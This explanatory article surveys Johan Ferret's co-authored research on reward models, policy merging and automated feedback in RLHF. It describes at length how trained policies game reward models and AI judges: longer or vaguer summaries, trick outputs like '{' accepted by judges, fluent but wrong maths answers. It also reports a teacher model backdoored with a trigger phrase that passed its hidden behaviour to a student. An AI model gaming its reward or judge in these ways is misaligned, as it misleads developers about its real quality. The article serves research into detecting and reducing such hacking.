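# Johan Ferret's work on robust reward models and policy merging for RLHF

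## Who is Johan Ferret, and what problem do these papers address?

Johan Ferret is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Ferret has co-written several papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. The best known are WARM, WARP and BOND. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, the networks that score answers during training. WARP averages the parameters of several trained language models, and BOND trains a model to imitate the best of many sampled answers. Much of this work concerns reward hacking, where a model trained to raise a score can do so without improving the quality the score should measure, or even while damaging it.

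### Career and doctoral research

According to a personal web page, Ferret earned an engineering degree in computer science and applied mathematics at Télécom Paris and a master's degree in machine learning at École Polytechnique, then spent two years as a research engineer at the company DreamQuark. Ferret then completed a doctorate at Google Brain and Inria Lille, a centre of the French national institute for computer science, advised by Olivier Pietquin and Philippe Preux. The page gives Ferret's current employer as Google DeepMind. It is old enough to mention Bard, the former name of Google's chatbot, but Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of language models that anyone can download, also lists Ferret as a core contributor.

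Ferret's doctoral thesis, *On Actions that Matter* (2022), deals with credit assignment and interpretability. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, describes credit assignment as the challenge of associating actions with their long-term consequences. Suppose an agent in a maze picks up a key, wanders for two hundred steps, then opens a door and receives its only reward. The learning algorithm has to identify that picking up the key mattered and that most of the wandering did not. *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Ferret, Raphaël Marinier, Matthieu Geist and Pietquin, approached this problem with self-attention. Transformers, the network design behind current language models, use self-attention to compute how much each element of a sequence should count when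 processing another. In a record of an agent's steps, these weights can link a reward to earlier steps. The "transfer" in the title means applying what an agent learned in one task to a different one.

Three other papers from Ferret's doctoral years address related questions. *Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic* encourages an agent to explore by rewarding it for behaving differently from an adversary that imitates it. CRIStAL's *Thesis of Yannis Flet-Berliac*, the abstract of the first author's thesis, describes this idea in general terms. In *There Is No Turning Back*, agents learn without human labels to take account of whether an action can be undone. *Lazy-MDPs* aims to make an agent's behaviour easier to interpret by having it learn when to act.

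Ferret is one of many authors on the later papers about language models. The *Johan Ferret* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Ferret last of seven authors on WARM, second of ten on WARP and fourth of twenty on BOND. Alexandre Ramé is first author of WARM and WARP, and Pier Giuseppe Sessa is first author of BOND. In machine learning, last place often marks a senior or supervising role, but author order does not prove who had which idea.

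### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers fine-tune it on example answers to produce the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model. Good example answers are expensive to write, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one, so developers next collect preference pairs. For each pair, a rater sees two answers to a prompt *x* and picks one. The preferred answer is *y⁺* and the rejected one is *y⁻*.

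These pairs serve to train the reward model. It usually begins as a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, *r(x, y)*, for an answer *y* to the prompt *x*. To get from choices to numbers, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

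P(*y⁺* preferred to *y⁻*) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Training then minimizes the average of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

over all the pairs. If the two answers get equal scores, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. So training pushes the scores of preferred answers up relative to rejected ones. Only differences matter, and adding ten points to every answer would change nothing, which means that a raw reward score has no natural zero.

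In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective has two terms:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy π. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the SFT model. The divergence is the average, over answers written by the policy, of log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ), the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under π than under the SFT model. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) write this coefficient as α and note that the penalty limits drift but can also leave the policy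 undertrained, and that it adds another setting to tune.

Best-of-N sampling uses the same reward model without training the policy. The SFT model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Researchers use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N for the KL divergence between the resulting behaviour and the SFT model. This is about 1.2 for N = 8 and about 5.9 for N = 1,000, so the behaviour stays fairly close to the SFT model even when N is large. The drawback is that every answer a user gets takes N answers' worth of computation.

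### Reward hacking

Both methods rely on the reward model, which is only an estimate made from a limited set of comparisons. Checking whether its score still tracks quality would mean paying people to compare fresh answers throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by replacing the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized language models against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N sampling with N as high as 60,000, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

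The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, reached a peak and then fell, even though nothing in the training signal had changed for the worse. Gao and colleagues found that simple curves describe the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for coefficients fitted to the data, the curves are:

- best-of-N sampling: gold reward = d(a − b·d)
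- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and b reflects how strongly overoptimization reduces that gain. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, and the whole gain is gone at d = a/b. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the second point has four times the KL divergence of the first. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing data only up to N = 1,000 and then tested it on much larger N, so its fit there was a real prediction.

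Larger proxy models had a smaller b, and more preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The result on the KL penalty matters most for what Ferret and colleagues later tried. Gao and colleagues varied β in their reinforcement learning runs and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on β itself. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much like ending training sooner. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, tuning β can avoid the worst of the decline but cannot raise the peak, which requires a better reward model or a better way of moving the policy. Reinforcement learning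 also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for both the gains and the losses, so the same KL value does not mean the same amount of optimization in both methods.

Collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would then raise the ceiling set by the data by only about 22%. In their theoretical model, this ceiling applies to any method of turning comparisons into a reward model, so better methods can approach it but not exceed it. The theoretical model makes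 the simplifying assumption that the qualities of different answers are independent, whereas a real reward model starts from a pretrained network and can apply what it learns from one answer to similar ones.

### Why reward models fail

Ramé and colleagues trace reward hacking to two difficulties, which they designed WARM to address. The first is distribution shift. Developers collect the preference pairs in advance, but the policy changes during training, so the reward model has to score answers increasingly unlike those it learned from. If it has seen few kinds of answer, it may rely on features that happened to correlate with quality in its data. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The reward model may also give unfamiliar answers extreme scores,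 and high scores push the policy to produce even less familiar answers.

The second difficulty is inconsistent labels. Raters get tired, misunderstand the task or disagree about what a good answer is, and some rely on easy cues such as length, bullet points or politeness. Ramé and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72.6% between labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose at random. Labels produced by a language model are cheaper but have their own flaws, such as sensitivity to the wording of the instructions.

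In the gold-model experiment, the labels were fully consistent because the gold model always "preferred" the answer it scored higher. The gold reward still collapsed, so reward hacking does not require noisy labels. Gao and colleagues also consider a toy case where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise, and if the noise and the true reward have equal variance, only half of the apparent improvement is real. But the true reward never falls in this case. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to answers moving outside the range on which the reward model was trained, which is the distribution shift that Ramé and colleagues describe.

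Labelling errors can also be systematic. If most raters favour long answers, a reward model learns to treat longer answers as better, and a gold model trained on similar judgments will share the mistake. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, which measures the gap between a reward model and its labels but not between the labels and what people actually want. The same limitation applies to any experiment that detects reward hacking with a second reward model, including those on WARM and WARP.

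### What the papers say about safety

According to Ramé and colleagues, reward hacking produces clumsy or needlessly long text and makes it hard to choose which version of a model to keep, since the score no longer separates good versions from bad ones. It can also encourage sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and amplify social biases. The harm they call most critical is that misalignment, a gap between what a model does and what its developers intended, "can escalate into safety risks" as language models enter everyday life and important decisions.

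However, Ferret and six co-authors present WARM as only a partial remedy. It improves the reward model but does not address the other problems of RLHF, so they want it considered "within the larger context of responsible AI". Ferret's public record on AI risk appears to consist of co-authored papers such as the WARM paper, rather than talks, interviews or posts, so it offers little basis for attributing a separate personal position to Ferret.

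## Can automated feedback replace human raters without being exploited?

Human preference labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually gather them once, before training starts. Ferret co-wrote three papers that replace them with scores or labels from another model, and a fourth on what happens when a model learns from an imperfect teacher. On several tasks, people liked the results of automated feedback at least as much as those of human feedback. But each automated signal had flaws that a model could exploit during training. The three later papers train models on newly generated answers, which helps with outdated data but doesn't correct the mistakes of the model giving the feedback.

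### Rewarding summaries that follow from the article

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first should also accept the second. An article about a fall in a company's profits this year entails "profits fell" but does not entail "profits fell for the second year in a row". In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used entailment to discourage invented facts in summaries. Ferret is one of the paper's three joint first authors.

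Their reward comes from an existing classifier with 11 billion parameters. It reads the article and the finished summary and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. The reward is the logarithm of this probability, so a summary with a probability of 0.9 earns about −0.1 and one with 0.1 earns −2.3. Entailment alone would favour summaries that say very little, so Roit and colleagues added a KL penalty, with weight α:

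total reward = (1 − α) · log P(article entails summary) + α · log( π_SFT(y|x) / π(y|x) )

They trained mainly on XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary. Earlier researchers had found that the rest of the article supports only about 20% of these sentences, so a model that imitates them learns to make things up.

With α = 0.1, the share of summaries that passed the classifier rose from 63.9% for the SFT model to 94.7%. Human raters, who checked summaries of 100 articles and were told to reject any unsupported detail, accepted 56.6%, up from 27.3%. The classifier passed far more summaries than the raters did both before and after training, but its pass rate rose by 31 points and theirs by 29, so most of the measured gain seems to be real.

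Average summary length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens (words or pieces of words), yet raters found the relevant information in 78% of the summaries, compared with 62%. But some of the improvement came from giving less information. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases from a more cautious run (α = 0.2) in which the classifier's label changed during training. The new summary had dropped a detail in 27 cases and become vaguer in 13, for example by replacing "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth".

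A policy with 220 million parameters took this much further and learned to write summaries half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues call this hacking the reward, and it did not happen with policies of 770 million or 11 billion parameters. Most of the largest policy's remaining errors were small additions, such as names, places and job titles that the article never mentioned. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, so training with it as the reward could not remove them.

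### Asking a language model which answer is better

An entailment classifier covers only one aspect of quality. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), whose eleven authors include Ferret, replaced the human raters with an AI model. Anthropic researchers had introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in 2022 but had not compared it directly with human feedback.

The judge in the main experiments was PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. Its prompt contains instructions, the context and two candidate answers, and ends with "Preferred Response=". Lee and colleagues read off the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to sum to one, which gives a label such as 0.6 to 0.4. They run the prompt twice, once with the answers in each order, and average the results, because language models tend to favour whichever answer is in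 a particular position. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so in 56%. They then train an ordinary reward model on the labels, and the rest of the process is the same as in RLHF.

Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the SFT model's 71% of the time, and the RLHF policy's 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In direct comparisons, neither RLAIF nor RLHF had a significant advantage on either task. On a third task, evaluators rated 88% of RLAIF answers harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT model. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost about $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a human.

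Both methods gained partly from writing longer summaries. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates fell to 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF. Both policies also tended to add stray full stops and spaces at the end of their summaries, possibly because the reward models favoured them. Lee and colleagues removed these before the evaluation, so the human win rates do not reflect this flaw.

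The judge's labels matched human preferences on 78% of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73–77% agreement among human raters, but they had kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident, which probably made agreement easier. Agreement with human labels is also an imperfect guide to how well a reward model will work in training. A reward model produced with a simple prompt matched human preferences 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for one produced with a more detailed prompt. Yet people preferred the policy trained with the detailed-prompt reward model in 59% of comparisons.

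Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model. In direct RLAIF, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by their probabilities and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. With the small PaLM 2 model as judge in both cases, evaluators preferred direct RLAIF to the standard version 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. One likely reason is that distribution shift makes a trained reward model outdated, while the judge can rate any new answer. Another is that training a reward model to imitate the judge loses information, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

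### New answers at every step

Outdated data are a bigger problem for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes DPO as solving the same problem as RLHF without a separate reward model. The method rests on a mathematical fact about the RLHF objective. For the policy π that maximizes it, the reward of an answer equals β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since only differences between rewards matter, the extra term cancels. DPO can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the loss that normally trains a reward model:

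loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_SFT(y⁺|x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_SFT(y⁻|x) ] )

At the start, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

The answers in this loss usually come from a fixed dataset, and often other models wrote them. The policy may learn which of two unfamiliar answers is better without ever getting feedback on the mistakes it makes itself, and the mismatch grows as the policy changes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, proposed a method called OAIF to avoid this. According to the paper's list of contributions, Ferret and Mathieu Blondel supervised the work and helped write the paper. Each training step has three parts:

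1. The current policy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A language model judges which answer is better.
3. The policy takes one DPO step on this new pair.

The model trains on online data, meaning answers sampled from its current version. The same procedure works with other losses for learning directly from preference pairs.

Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the policy and PaLM 2 Large as the judge. On Reddit summaries, human raters preferred online DPO in 64% of comparisons and DPO on fixed data in 8%, and the rest were ties. When raters compared four methods at once, they chose online DPO 58% of the time, fixed-data DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%. In automatic evaluation by Gemini Pro, the fixed-data version started to get worse after about 3,500 steps, while the online version kept improving. Online DPO produced longer answers, but raters also scored it higher than the other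 methods at equal length.

The comparison with fixed-data DPO changes both the data, from fixed to online, and the labeler, from humans to PaLM 2 Large. A further experiment with smaller judges helps to separate the two effects. The table gives the percentage of Reddit summaries on which Gemini Pro preferred online DPO to each alternative.

| Judge used for online DPO | vs SFT model | vs fixed-data DPO | vs RLAIF | vs RLHF |
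|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 82 | 36 | 41 | 50 |
| PaLM 2 Small | 87 | 47 | 52 | 64 |
| PaLM 2 Large | 95 | 82 | 82 | 87 |

In Gemini Pro's evaluation, online DPO with the weakest judge lost to DPO trained on old human labels. That online run used newly generated answers, as the others did, so most of online DPO's advantage depended on having a good judge. Human raters saw a smaller difference, scoring the online run 3.41 out of 5 and DPO on old labels 3.46. Gemini Pro agrees with human preferences only about 70% of the time.

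New answers are also of limited use if an outdated reward model judges them. Guo and colleagues trained one model using online DPO with the reward model from their RLAIF experiment, and it won less than 30% of comparisons against a model trained using online DPO with PaLM 2 Large judging directly.

A prompted judge is easy to redirect, which can be useful or risky. When Guo and colleagues asked it to favor "helpful and very short" answers, average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, but the human quality score also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26, barely above the SFT model's 3.19. A badly worded instruction could reduce quality in the same way by accident.

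### When a student copies its teacher too well

Lee and colleagues point out that training a reward model on a judge's labels is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Developers also distil large language models into smaller ones, often just before RLHF. Tiapkin, Calandriello, Ferret and colleagues (2025) asked in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* whether a student can exploit its teacher's errors the way a policy exploits a reward model.

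This is normally impossible to measure, because the ideal distribution of answers is unknown. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore used the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model, the oracle, as the ideal distribution. They first trained an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student on a limited number of the oracle's answers (25,000 for XSum). They then trained the student, without the oracle, to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on 200,000 prompts. Teacher hacking occurs when the student keeps getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the oracle. They measured both distances on prompts the student had not trained on, which distinguishes teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting, where a model improves only on its training data.

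When the student trained for 50 passes on a fixed set of teacher answers, it first moved closer to the oracle and then away from it, even as it kept getting closer to the teacher. The same happened in translation and instruction following. It did not happen with online data, whether the teacher or the student wrote the new answers. Replacing 10% of the fixed data with new student answers stopped the distance to the oracle from growing, and replacing half removed the effect. Training for one to three passes also avoided it.

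Tiapkin and colleagues suggest that developers without an oracle could look for signs of hacking by plotting the student's distance to the teacher against training time, with both axes logarithmic. With online data, the distance shrinks as a power of training time, so the plot is a straight line, but with fixed data the line bends at about the time hacking begins.

Another of their experiments shows the limits of this sign. They kept the number of training answers constant but used a half or a fifth as many prompts, with several answers to each. On XSum, the distance to the oracle got worse while the distance to the teacher hardly changed, so a developer tracking only the distance to the teacher would have missed the damage. Less varied prompts also hurt instruction following but made almost no difference in translation, where the sentences were already short and similar.

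### Can new answers make up for a bad judge?

Online data remove one source of error in distillation, but they don't correct the teacher's mistakes, because the loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which researchers gave a teacher a hidden harmful behaviour activated by a trigger phrase. A student without this behaviour learned it when the training prompts contained the trigger, even though it also got better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger.

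Reinforcement learning can make a judge's mistakes matter more because it searches for whatever scores well. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this on school mathematics problems. The policies wrote new answers at every step, and a fixed language model judged them without seeing the correct solution. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the judge's acceptance rate on unseen problems rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge from a different model family, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy stayed level, though acceptance still rose. Many of the accepted answers were fluent solutions that contained a mistake, such as a wrong final sum.

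Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers to check whether the training method was at fault. The larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy then improved by about 5 points, which it had not done under any judge. The smaller policy showed no clear improvement even with this reward, so its lack of progress under the judges is weaker evidence against them. The runs had no KL penalty, and all the judges were much smaller than the best current models.

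Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, examined which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. Some judges accept an answer that consists only of "{" or "Thought process:". Training can reinforce such a trick only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates. If a policy writes 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. One that appears in 1% and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded only about 2.3 times, so the first should take hold sooner. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the trick with the highest product took hold first, while the trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

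Lyu and colleagues had planted the tricks in the policies beforehand because the tricks were otherwise extremely rare. Policies without them showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The result is therefore better evidence of which flaw a policy will find than of how often policies find one. It also means that testing a judge on a fixed set of bad answers isn't enough, because the danger depends on what the policy tends to write.

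Agreement with human labels can also be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that one judge matched human labels on 80% of the small subset used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set.

Correcting a judge model requires information from outside that model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tests one source, using Claude Opus 4.5 to give written feedback to a weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which also serves as the policy. This could fix errors that Opus recognizes, but not those that both models share. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the preferences of trained human experts as the gold standard.

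## Does averaging reward models reduce reward hacking?

A developer can train several reward models on the same preference data and combine them, so that one model's mistakes have less influence on the policy. WARM (weight averaged reward models) does this by averaging their parameters into a single network. In the original experiments, WARM raised the control reward and delayed its collapse, and two groups outside Google later got better results with it than with a single reward model. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the reward models have learned, and at least one method that needs less compute has since outperformed WARM.

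### How WARM works

Ramé and colleagues first train only the final scoring layer, with the rest of the network frozen. They then fine-tune M reward models on the same preference pairs, starting each with a copy of that trained layer.

Each run sees the pairs in a different order and can also use a different learning rate and dropout rate (the share of the network's units that training switches off at random). In a variant called Baklava, the reward models start from different checkpoints saved after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The name refers to the diamond shape the runs make in a diagram as they branch out and merge again.

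The last step is a plain average of the parameters φ:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

If a parameter equals 0.2 in one reward model and 0.4 in another, it equals 0.3 in their average. Training M reward models takes M times as much compute as training one, but the averaged model is the same size as a single model and scores answers just as fast. Prediction ensembling requires keeping all M models in memory and running each of them on every answer the policy generates.

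### Why averaged networks still work

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually ruins them. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so the average may mix units that do unrelated jobs. WARM depends on a property called linear mode connectivity. For two reward models φ₁ and φ₂ and any λ between 0 and 1, it requires that

Acc( (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂ ) ≥ (1 − λ) · Acc(φ₁) + λ · Acc(φ₂)

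where Acc is the share of preference pairs that a model ranks correctly. If one model scores 75% and the other 77%, the model halfway between them must score at least 76%.

Fine-tuned models can have this property because fine-tuning moves them only a short distance from the pretrained model they share, and models with parameters between theirs also work well. Networks trained from scratch lack the property, even if they start from the same random parameters. The runs therefore have to differ enough to make different mistakes but stay close enough for averaging to work. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run, which takes less compute, but this improved accuracy less.

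When two models are close together, the score is almost a linear function of the parameters, so averaging the parameters gives nearly the same scores as averaging the predictions. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this on 92,000 pairs of summaries from models that had not produced the training data. Both kinds of average ranked the pairs better than the individual models, but all the accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

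### What weight averaging filters out

Weight averaging did slightly better than prediction ensembling on these unfamiliar summaries. To explain why, Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified two-layer reward model. The first layer detects features of an answer, and the second gives each detected feature a weight in the score. Let *f* equal 1 if a training run has learned a given feature and 0 if it hasn't, and let *p* be the probability that a run learns it. The feature has to pass through both layers, so its contribution to the score is proportional to *f · f*.

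- Prediction ensembling averages the finished scores. Since *f · f = f*, the feature's average contribution is *p*.
- Weight averaging averages each layer separately. The feature has strength *p* in the first layer and *p* in the second, so it contributes *p · p = p²*.

Suppose that 90% of runs learn a feature that reflects real quality and 20% learn one that reflects noise in the data. The first feature then counts 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as much as the second under prediction ensembling, and 0.81/0.04 = 20.25 times as much under weight averaging. These are the limits for many runs. With M runs, a feature learned by a fraction p of runs contributes p² + p(1 − p)/M on average under weight averaging, so the ratio is about 7 for two runs and 12 for six.

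If every run learns to reward length, then *p* = 1 and *p²* = 1, and averaging leaves the bias intact. Length also gains influence relative to features that only some runs learn. It counts twice as much as a useful feature learned by half the runs under prediction ensembling, and four times as much under weight averaging. Averaging favours whatever the runs have in common, whether or not it relates to quality. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would probably reproduce a preference for length shared by the individual models.

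With L layers instead of two, the same reasoning would give *p* to the power L. The derivation assumes unlimited training data, orthogonal (non-overlapping) features, inputs that combine these features with little noise, and runs that learn each feature either completely or not at all. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, so the result may explain WARM's behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

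Ramé and colleagues tested the idea by flipping 25% of the training labels at random. No general rule connects these errors, so a model can fit them only by memorizing individual pairs, and different runs should do this in different ways. As expected, weight averaging reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than prediction ensembling did. It was slightly less accurate on the correct training labels and more accurate on unfamiliar summaries, though the gain was again less than a percentage point in the paper's main example. Random flips are a favourable test for WARM, however, because averaging is less likely to remove a systematic error, which every run can learn.

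### Does a better reward model lead to a better policy?

The main experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. The reward models were PaLM-XXS, a small Google language model. A much larger model, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels. The control reward came from PaLM-XS, which is larger than the reward models and had different pretraining. Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries, so WARM with M = 6 is the average of the best six.

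In best-of-N sampling, with N up to 1,000, WARM with two models chose summaries that had a higher control reward than those chosen by either model alone, and WARM with six models did better still. In reinforcement learning, the control reward rose and then collapsed, but with WARM it went higher and collapsed later. The best KL penalty was also weaker with WARM than with a single reward model, because the policy could move further from the SFT model before its quality fell. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, tuning the penalty alone had brought no such gain.

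Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak, possibly because the last four were the least accurate. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) gives a more extreme example of weak members making an ensemble worse. Across 13 small language models, a scoring method called FLIP averaged 34.5% accuracy on a standard benchmark, but a majority vote between FLIP and three other methods reached only 20.4%.

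In the WARM paper's best-known result, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. PaLM-L judged the comparisons and had also produced the training labels. A reward model that fits these labels more closely also passes on more of PaLM-L's biases, which helps the policy win. The result is good evidence that WARM captured PaLM-L's preferences better, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the summaries, since the paper includes no human evaluation.

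The two policies were also trained for different numbers of steps, 3,500 for WARM and 3,000 for the single reward model. Comparing each at its best would be reasonable, since a developer would want to stop training there, but Ramé and colleagues identify only the WARM policy as the best of its kind. They also compare policies at equal numbers of steps, but report the results as curves over training rather than as a single win rate.

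The comparison with prediction ensembling is better controlled, because WARM with M = 2 and the two-model ensemble use the same two reward models and differ only in that WARM averages their parameters while the ensemble averages their scores. WARM reached a clearly higher control reward, and the ensemble still showed early reward hacking. Ramé and colleagues did not run larger ensembles because of the compute required, so their results don't show whether six averaged models outperform an ensemble of six.

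### What an ensemble can do that WARM can't

An ensemble produces several scores for each answer, and their disagreement can serve as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

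- the mean
- the lowest score (worst-case optimization)
- the mean minus λ times the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization)

Suppose five models give an answer the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. The mean is 3, the lowest score is 2, and the uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 3 − 0.5 · 4 = 1. A second answer that gets 2.5 from every model scores 2.5 under all three rules. The first answer therefore ranks higher under the mean, because one model gave it a 7, while the second ranks higher under the other two rules.

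In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, all three rules raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, while the two conservative rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the gold score.

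Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning on correctly labelled data. The variance between the five scores almost tripled when the policy optimized their mean, but rose only slightly when the objective penalized variance. WARM returns only one score, so it has no variance between scores that could serve as a warning.

Keeping that signal takes a lot of storage if every model is separate. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates that ten reward models need about 90 GB, which implies about 9 GB for their weight average. A compromise is to give one network several output layers. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a network with three such layers led to a gold reward similar to that of three separate reward models. It still produces three scores to compare, although they all depend on the same underlying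 network.

### Mistakes that every model makes

Disagreement is useful only if the models make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues examined how much the models differ in practice. They pretrained T5, an openly available Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained copy.

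The reward models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, but they disagreed on answers chosen by best-of-N sampling or written by a policy after reinforcement learning. They disagreed more when their pretraining differed. In best-of-N sampling on Reddit summaries, a single reward model gave a win rate of 85.3% against the SFT model. An ensemble of five with shared pretraining gave 87.3%, and five with separate pretraining gave 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, but ensembles also did better than single models when a prompted PaLM 2 model was the judge.

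WARM cannot use the type of diversity that helped most in these experiments, because separate pretraining destroys the linear mode connectivity that WARM needs. Weight averaging can combine only networks of the same shape with shared pretraining, while an ensemble can combine models with different pretraining or even different architectures.

Much of the reward hacking remained even with the more diverse ensembles. When policies were trained for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. The policy trained with the ensemble to summarize Reddit posts doubled the length of its summaries. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual consistency, as Roit and colleagues had, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Most of the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores for the same changes, so averaging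 their scores could not prevent those changes.

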